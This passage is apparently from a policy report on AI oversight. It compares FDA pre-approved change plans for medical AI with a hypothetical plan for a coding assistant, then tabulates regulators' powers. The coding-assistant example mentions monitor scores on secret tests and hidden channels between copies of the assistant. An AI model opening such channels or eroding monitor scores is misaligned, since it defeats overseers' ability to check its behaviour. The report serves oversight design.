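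### Approving changes in advance

A full review for every update would be slow and would give developers a strong incentive to call their updates minor. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can avoid this problem for medical devices by reviewing planned changes in advance. Since the end of 2022, manufacturers have been able to include a predetermined change control plan when they apply to sell a device. Under the FDA's guidance for AI devices, the plan should include a description of the changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

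Suppose a company sells software that detects strokes on brain scans. Its plan might allow it to retrain the software for a second brand of scanner, as long as the new version finds at least 95% of the strokes in a fixed set of test scans. If the retrained version finds only 93%, the company can't release it under the plan. If the company wants the software to detect tumours as well, it has to submit a new application, because the plan doesn't cover that.

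Similarly, under the EU's rules for high-risk AI systems, a change that the provider planned for in the original assessment doesn't count as a substantial modification, so it doesn't require a new assessment. Legislators have postponed these rules to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

A plan for the web shop's coding assistant could work the same way. It might allow the vendor to go from two loops to three if a monitor's score on a secret set of tests falls by no more than 0.05 and the assistant gains no new permissions. A fourth loop or any hidden channel between copies of the assistant would need a full review. The vendor would know these limits before it started training.

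The limits should be measured from the version the reviewer originally approved, not from the latest one. Otherwise the vendor could release five updates that each lower the monitor's score by 0.05, a total of a quarter of the scale, without breaking the plan.

The comparison with medical devices has limits. The stroke software does one job, and doctors can establish whether a scan showed a stroke. A general-purpose model does thousands of jobs, so a change that looks harmless in the planned tests could cause trouble in a task nobody thought to test. The FDA's supervision after approval is also patchy, judging by the small share of AI devices with a prospective surveillance study. Finally, a plan of this kind assumes that an authority approved the product, so for now an American frontier developer could adopt one only voluntarily, perhaps by writing it into its Californian framework.

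### Who has which powers

The table includes the FDA for comparison. "Stop" means preventing or reversing a release because of the risk it poses.

| Body | Require evidence | Inspect | Fine | Restrict or stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's leadership | Yes, from its own staff | Yes | No | Yes, at any stage |
| European Commission | Yes | Yes, including source code | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes, on the EU market after release |
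| California's authorities | Public reports, summaries on internal use, incident reports | The act provides for no inspections or audits | Up to $1 million per violation, through the courts | The transparency act gives no such power |
| New York's authorities | Similar reports and a disclosure statement | The act requires no audit | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations | No approval needed before release |
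| Illinois's authorities | Similar reports, a disclosure statement and a yearly audit report | Through the auditor that the developer hires | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations | No safety approval needed, but operating without a disclosure statement is illegal |
| Independent verification organization in California | Only what the developer agrees to | Only what the developer agrees to | No | No, though it can withhold its approval |
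| Auditor under the White House accord | Only what the developer agrees to | Only what the developer agrees to | No | No |
| FDA, for medical devices | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, before and after release |
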